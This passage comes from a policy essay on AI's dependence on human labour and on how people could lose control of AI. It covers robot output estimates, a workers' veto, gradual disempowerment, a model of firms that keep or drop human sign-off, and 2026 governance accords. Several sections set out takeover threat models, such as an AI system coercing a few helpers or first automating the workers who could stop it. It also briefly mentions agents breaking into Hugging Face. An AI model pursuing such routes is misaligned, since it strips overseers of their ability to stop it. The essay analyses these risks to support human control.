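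The table takes Lee's lower figure of 100 million robots and gives the year in which total production would reach it, if no robot ever broke down:

| Output in 2030 | No growth after 2030 | 50% more each year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2063 | 2037 | 2035 |
| 10 million | 2039 | 2034 | 2033 |

Meeting Cotra's date of early 2036 therefore requires either a very good start or years of doubling output. That is conceivable, since humanoid output has recently doubled about every six months. But robots break down, and if factories only replace worn-out machines, the number in service settles at yearly output multiplied by working life in years. Ten million robots a year that last ten years would keep 100 million in service. If each lasted a week, as in Lee's example, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. Durability therefore matters at least as much as output,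 and it is what the factory trials have shown least about.

Lee expects specialized machines to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest. He has said that a rapid rise in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. This year's shipments are a step in that direction, but only a small number of humanoids are doing useful work.

### How few people would be enough

Full self-sufficiency is a demanding milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker versions matter more for policy. These are defined by how many people a given AI population would still need and whether those people must be experts. For example, someone wearing a head camera and an earpiece could follow instructions to replace a pump without knowing what the pump does.

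Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers might one day be enough, and he thought that was far too few. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, he argued, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that robots can't. There are similar jobs on telephone poles, in forests and in crawl spaces all over the world. He put the total at tens of millions, though he said he didn't know the exact number.

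AI could also stop needing human expertise and human labor at different times. It might learn everything a TSMC engineer knows while robots were still too clumsy for the manual work, and then it would need many people but hardly any experts. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, starting with how automated TSMC is now, and to track how the number of people it needs falls. If that number fell from a million to 1,000, an AI system trying to take over would need only a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

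### When people only get in the way

Cotra has also defined stronger milestones, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. They compare what happens to an industry if it loses its people with what happens if it loses its AI. *Adequacy* is the point at which the machines can produce anything at all without people. At *parity*, losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. *Supremacy* means that output would rise if the people left. For a fab that makes 100 wafers an hour with both, the invented numbers might be:

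| Milestone | Wafers an hour without people | Wafers an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 50 | 45 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

Chess has already passed the last of these. A human partner can avoid harming a chess program only by agreeing with its every move.

*AI production supremacy* applies this to the whole chain of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power stations. Cotra thinks it would bring supremacy at practically any physical task with a measurable result, from mining ore to launching a rocket, and that every country would by then rely on an automated military. She expects AI to reach supremacy in research first, after which production would mostly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots. Most of the decades in Lee's estimate are for that last step.

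After AI supremacy, when people would only slow a fab down, the need for human work would not protect anyone. A company could still choose to keep people in the fab so that they could veto what the AI does, but it would make fewer wafers with each person it kept.

### Control without self-sufficiency

Even if AI still needs people to do physical work for 50 years, Lee's median forecast, it could take control much earlier. Cotra notes that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Lee largely agrees, and thinks AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, with people wearing earpieces and following its instructions. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

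The main objection to relying on the bottleneck is that people can be needed without being in charge, as with Anthropic's code reviewers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a stage in which AI draws up designs and manages the people who build them.

Small parts of this arrangement already exist. At Hyundai's factory in Singapore, where robots do about half of all tasks, robot dogs have followed human workers and recorded what they made. An AI system compared the recordings with a standard and raised an alarm when a worker made a mistake. Samsung plans to have AI agents take over the foreman's job. Managers at both companies still decide what the factories make.

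### Withholding the work

The reply to this objection is that people whose work is indispensable can refuse to do it. The long supply chain helps them, because if one stage with no substitute stops, every later stage stops once stocks run out. Companies and governments can also interrupt the chain. ASML could decline to serve a customer, and a government could ban exports of ASML's machines.

A strike at ASML or TSMC would prevent new chips, but those already installed could go on running for years. Data centre technicians could shut down AI systems much sooner, and they would have strong bargaining power. If the $50 billion Hyperion data centre has to pay for itself in five years, each idle day costs about $27 million, or $27,000 for each of its 1,000 permanent workers. But with losses that large, the operator could also offer an enormous bonus to anyone willing to come in.

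A refusal works only if too few people break it. Suppose a site has 1,000 trained technicians:

| Technicians needed to keep the site running | Technicians who must refuse to stop it |
|---|---|
| 500 | 501 |
| 100 | 901 |
| 10 | 991 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

Automation can therefore end the workers' veto long before it removes the last human job. A site that needs ten workers can't run without people, but ten who are frightened, loyal or well paid will keep it open. A union could make the 901 or even the 991 more likely to stay united, though it would do little to keep a threatened worker from giving in.

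The skill required matters even more than the number of workers. Only a small group can replace a fab engineer, and its members probably know one another and could organize. But if AI instructions through an earpiece can make anyone competent, any able adult on Earth could be a replacement. An AI system that needed 10,000 helpers would then have to persuade or coerce only about one adult in 500,000, and no strike could prevent that. The tacit knowledge Lee describes therefore gives power to the people who have it, and is also a reason to expect delay.

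Workers may lose their veto by doing their jobs, because companies can use recordings of their work to train AI. The robots at the bearing factory needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and better training data improved Figure's robots. An engineer who wears a camera so that the company can train its AI is helping to end her own veto. She could bargain over this before she agrees to wear the camera, as she would over pay, but only while the company still needs the recordings.

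An AI system that wanted to escape human control would also have a reason to automate some jobs before others. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that dependence on resources people control can shrink in stages, and describes hypothetical machines in space that import the components that are hard to make and build the bulky ones on site. On Earth, the equivalent would be to first replace the few workers who could stop everything, even if replacing a million warehouse staff would save more money. Anyone tracking Cotra's count of the people AI still needs should therefore also record who they are and how long the machines could run without them.

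## How competition acts on human control

An engineer can refuse to wear the camera that would help her employer train its AI, but a rival firm may pay someone else to wear one. If the rival then needs fewer people and grows faster, her refusal protects her job only while her employer survives. The directors of a furniture company who insist on reading every warehouse plan run a similar risk. Human vetoes like these will therefore last only if organizations that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't.

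### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known argument that humans can't keep control under competition. The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

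In the economy, competition acts on human control through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. But a firm can copy a trained AI worker for the price of the computing power, without payroll taxes or a minimum wage. As people come to expect AI to do a job, they stop training for it, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

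Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well on dividends or state benefits, but most economic activity no longer has much to do with what they want. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as data centres could outbid Texan households for electricity.

Culture has needed people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its community usually disappeared with that community. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, a harmful idea could spread without that check. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines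 of prompting could then bring it out in models from other companies.

Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public schooling and political rights. They also note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders, and it might be able to stop protests before they grew.

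Using one system to correct another can create new risks to human control. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them. Its loyalty to them would matter more, but it would have less reason to be loyal. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and that this could plausibly lead to extinction.

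The comparison with oil states is their best evidence, but it has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the need that helped create them, though Norway's government has never had to function without its citizens' work and taxes.

### Why people might push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse while the public looks on. In the past, workers have resisted. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals,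 who may find it easier to organize than the textile workers did.

Jedlička also thinks predictions can change what they predict. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A forecast of disempowerment could work the other way, by alarming people into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI itself, and he thinks it could come before any great technical breakthrough.

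Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would arrive in the same way everywhere, because the European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy.

Events in 2026 give him some support, because the public does not look passive. Texans elected a governor who had promised a longer pause on data centres, the town of Groton banned large ones, and California restricted dismissals by software. But the California law was much narrower than the one Newsom vetoed a year earlier, and business groups fought even this version.

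Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger, and that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance. They expect strikes and boycotts to lose their force as AI replaces workers and consumers have less to spend, and they expect an automated security service to make revolt harder. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether people will object early enough. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio only while the studio needs screenwriters. A law passed during that period could protect the screenwriters for longer, if the government still answers to voters.

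### Why change might be slow

Others, such as Arvind Narayanan, expect organizations to take decades to absorb AI, as factories did with electric power, and to stay in charge in the meantime. Old routines and past investments also make organizations hard to change, a pattern Jedlička calls lock-in. An early rule that a person must approve certain decisions could become just as hard to remove, but so could an early habit of letting agents work unsupervised.

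Delegation can also stay reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing authority to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they keep real decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Andon Labs has this kind of control over Luna, since it can overrule the agent, change its model or close the shop.

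The weakness of this view is that slow firms have to compete with fast ones. A family-owned wholesaler may take 40 years to trust an AI manager, but a new company with no staff to retrain could start with one. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to remove people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." That could take ten years or a hundred, depending on how much faster the firms that remove people grow.

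### A model of two groups of firms

Suppose that two groups of firms start out the same size. In the first, a person signs off every important decision, and the group grows 7% a year. In the second, AI systems decide alone, and the group grows 10% a year. If the first group grows at rate *g* and the second at rate *h*, the first group's share of the total after *t* years is:

share = 1 / (1 + ((1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*)

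After 25 years the first group has grown to 5.4 times its original size and the second to 10.8 times, so the first holds about a third of the total. The table also shows a faster economy, in which AI speeds up the growth of both groups, but that of the second much more.

| Yearly growth with sign-off | Yearly growth without | Share with sign-off after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
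| 7% | 10% | 47% | 43% | 33% |
| 10% | 40% | 23% | 8% | 0.2% |

All four growth rates are invented. Nobody has measured how much human sign-off slows a firm, and it may not slow firms at all yet. Luna's shop and Mona's café both lose money, and closer human control would probably have prevented Andon Labs' mistake with the toilet seat covers. But as agents improve, waiting for people to check their work will hold firms back more, as is already happening with code review at Anthropic.

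In the slower economy, firms with human sign-off would take about 80 years to fall to a tenth of the total, which leaves plenty of time to pass laws, hold elections and change course. In the faster economy they would take nine years, and some lawsuits take longer than that to resolve.

The firms with sign-off never shrink in this model. After 25 years of growth at 7%, their owners would be more than five times richer and might not feel that they had lost anything. Their disempowerment is relative, as it has been for powerful people before. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

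The model is too optimistic in assuming that firms never change groups. If one in twenty of the firms with sign-off gave it up each year, sign-off would cover about 8% of the total after 25 years in the slower economy, instead of a third. Most of the loss would come from firms changing their own rules rather than from competitors putting them out of business.

It is also too pessimistic because a firm whose AI decides alone may still have human owners who set its goals and can replace the system. The shares in the table measure how much of the economy runs without human approval of each decision, which is less than a loss of all human control. How much control the owners keep depends on whether they still understand what the firm is doing.

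### If everyone has to follow the rule

If a law requires both groups to obtain human sign-off and everyone obeys, they both grow 7% a year and each permanently keeps half of the total. Firms that want to keep people in charge are then no longer at a competitive disadvantage.

The law would slow growth. In the slower economy, the two groups together would be about a third smaller after 25 years than without the law. In the faster one, they would after ten years be only about a sixth of the size they could have reached without it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost to a restriction, the harder companies will try to get round it, so they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

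In the model, if a tenth of all firms secretly ignored the law, they would hold 18% of the total after 25 years in the slower economy and 55% after ten years in the faster one. A country that adopted the law alone would be in the same position as the firms that obeyed it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

This suggests making such rules early. While AI's advantage is small, a sign-off rule sacrifices little and there is little to gain by breaking it. But it is harder to win support for early rules, because the harm they are meant to prevent has not yet happened.

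### If sign-off prevents disasters

Human review may also pay for itself. Suppose the second group's 10% growth leaves out the cost of disasters that a reviewer would have stopped, such as an agent signing a ruinous contract. If these disasters destroyed an average of 2.7% of the group's value each year, the two groups would grow equally fast. For a single firm, that could mean losing 27% of its value in one disaster a decade. If the losses were larger, the firms with sign-off would grow faster, and competition would favour human control.

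This result depends on how good the reviewers are and how fast the economy grows. If reviewers caught only half of the disasters, losses would have to reach 5.3% a year before sign-off became profitable. If the group with sign-off grew 10% a year and the group without it grew 40%, even perfect reviewers would be profitable only if disasters destroyed more than a fifth of the second group's value every year. Sign-off can therefore be profitable while AI offers a modest advantage, but it is unlikely to remain so if that advantage becomes enormous.

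A firm deciding whether to keep human reviewers counts only the losses it bears. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face bore part of the cost. A law that makes companies pay for the damage their agents do gives them a commercial reason to keep reviewers. A generous liability shield, which critics fear Delaware's proposal would create, weakens that reason. Strict liability would also apply to every firm in the market without prescribing how they organize their decisions.

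### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises to set up four layers of control:

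1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes the company act on them.

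The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on the first target dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held the board committee's first meeting.

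The accord uses the same logic as a rule that binds both groups. If all six companies pay for auditors at the same time, none of them falls behind the others. However, the promises are about whether models break into systems or help make weapons. They don't limit how fast a company may develop AI or how many decisions it may delegate, so a company could keep every promise and still let agents choose all its research projects. Companies outside the six have not made these promises.

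American law may have more force than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, will probably compel executives to testify in its investigation of AI companies, according to Baker Botts. A new government task force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. If it decides they can, that would also affect companies that never signed the accord. The task force has 120 days to publish a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to lawyers at Crowell & Moring.

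The administration has otherwise preferred voluntary measures. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before their release. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and is a vice chair of the task force, has warned companies against using safety as an excuse to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His worry is reasonable, because a costly rule is easier for Google to follow than for a startup. But his warning also makes it harder for the leading companies to ask for rules, the only thing that would stop them from undercutting each other.

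### Talks between the United States and China

An American rule would not bind Chinese companies. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

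In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing good practice obliges neither country to adopt it. At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

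Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

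This is the closest the two rivals have come to a shared veto kept by choice, and it covers an area where speed matters a great deal. An army that waits for a human will be slower, so neither is likely to wait unless it expects the other to. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would meet it. That is even less time than California's overloaded reviewer had for a written warning. Neither government seems to have explained how it would check that the other was complying.

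The United States and China are still competing over AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on who can use some advanced chips and servers remotely, and China threatened countermeasures. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

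### Deterrence instead of agreement

Some strategists think states will restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance and no authority stands above them. It expects a state that feared a rival's bid for dominance to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

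Such a threat might deter a single huge project, since a rival could spot the data centres and power plants it needs. It would not deter ordinary delegation, because no government would bomb a rival country whose furniture companies had decided to stop reading their agents' proposals. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could consist almost entirely of decisions like those companies made.
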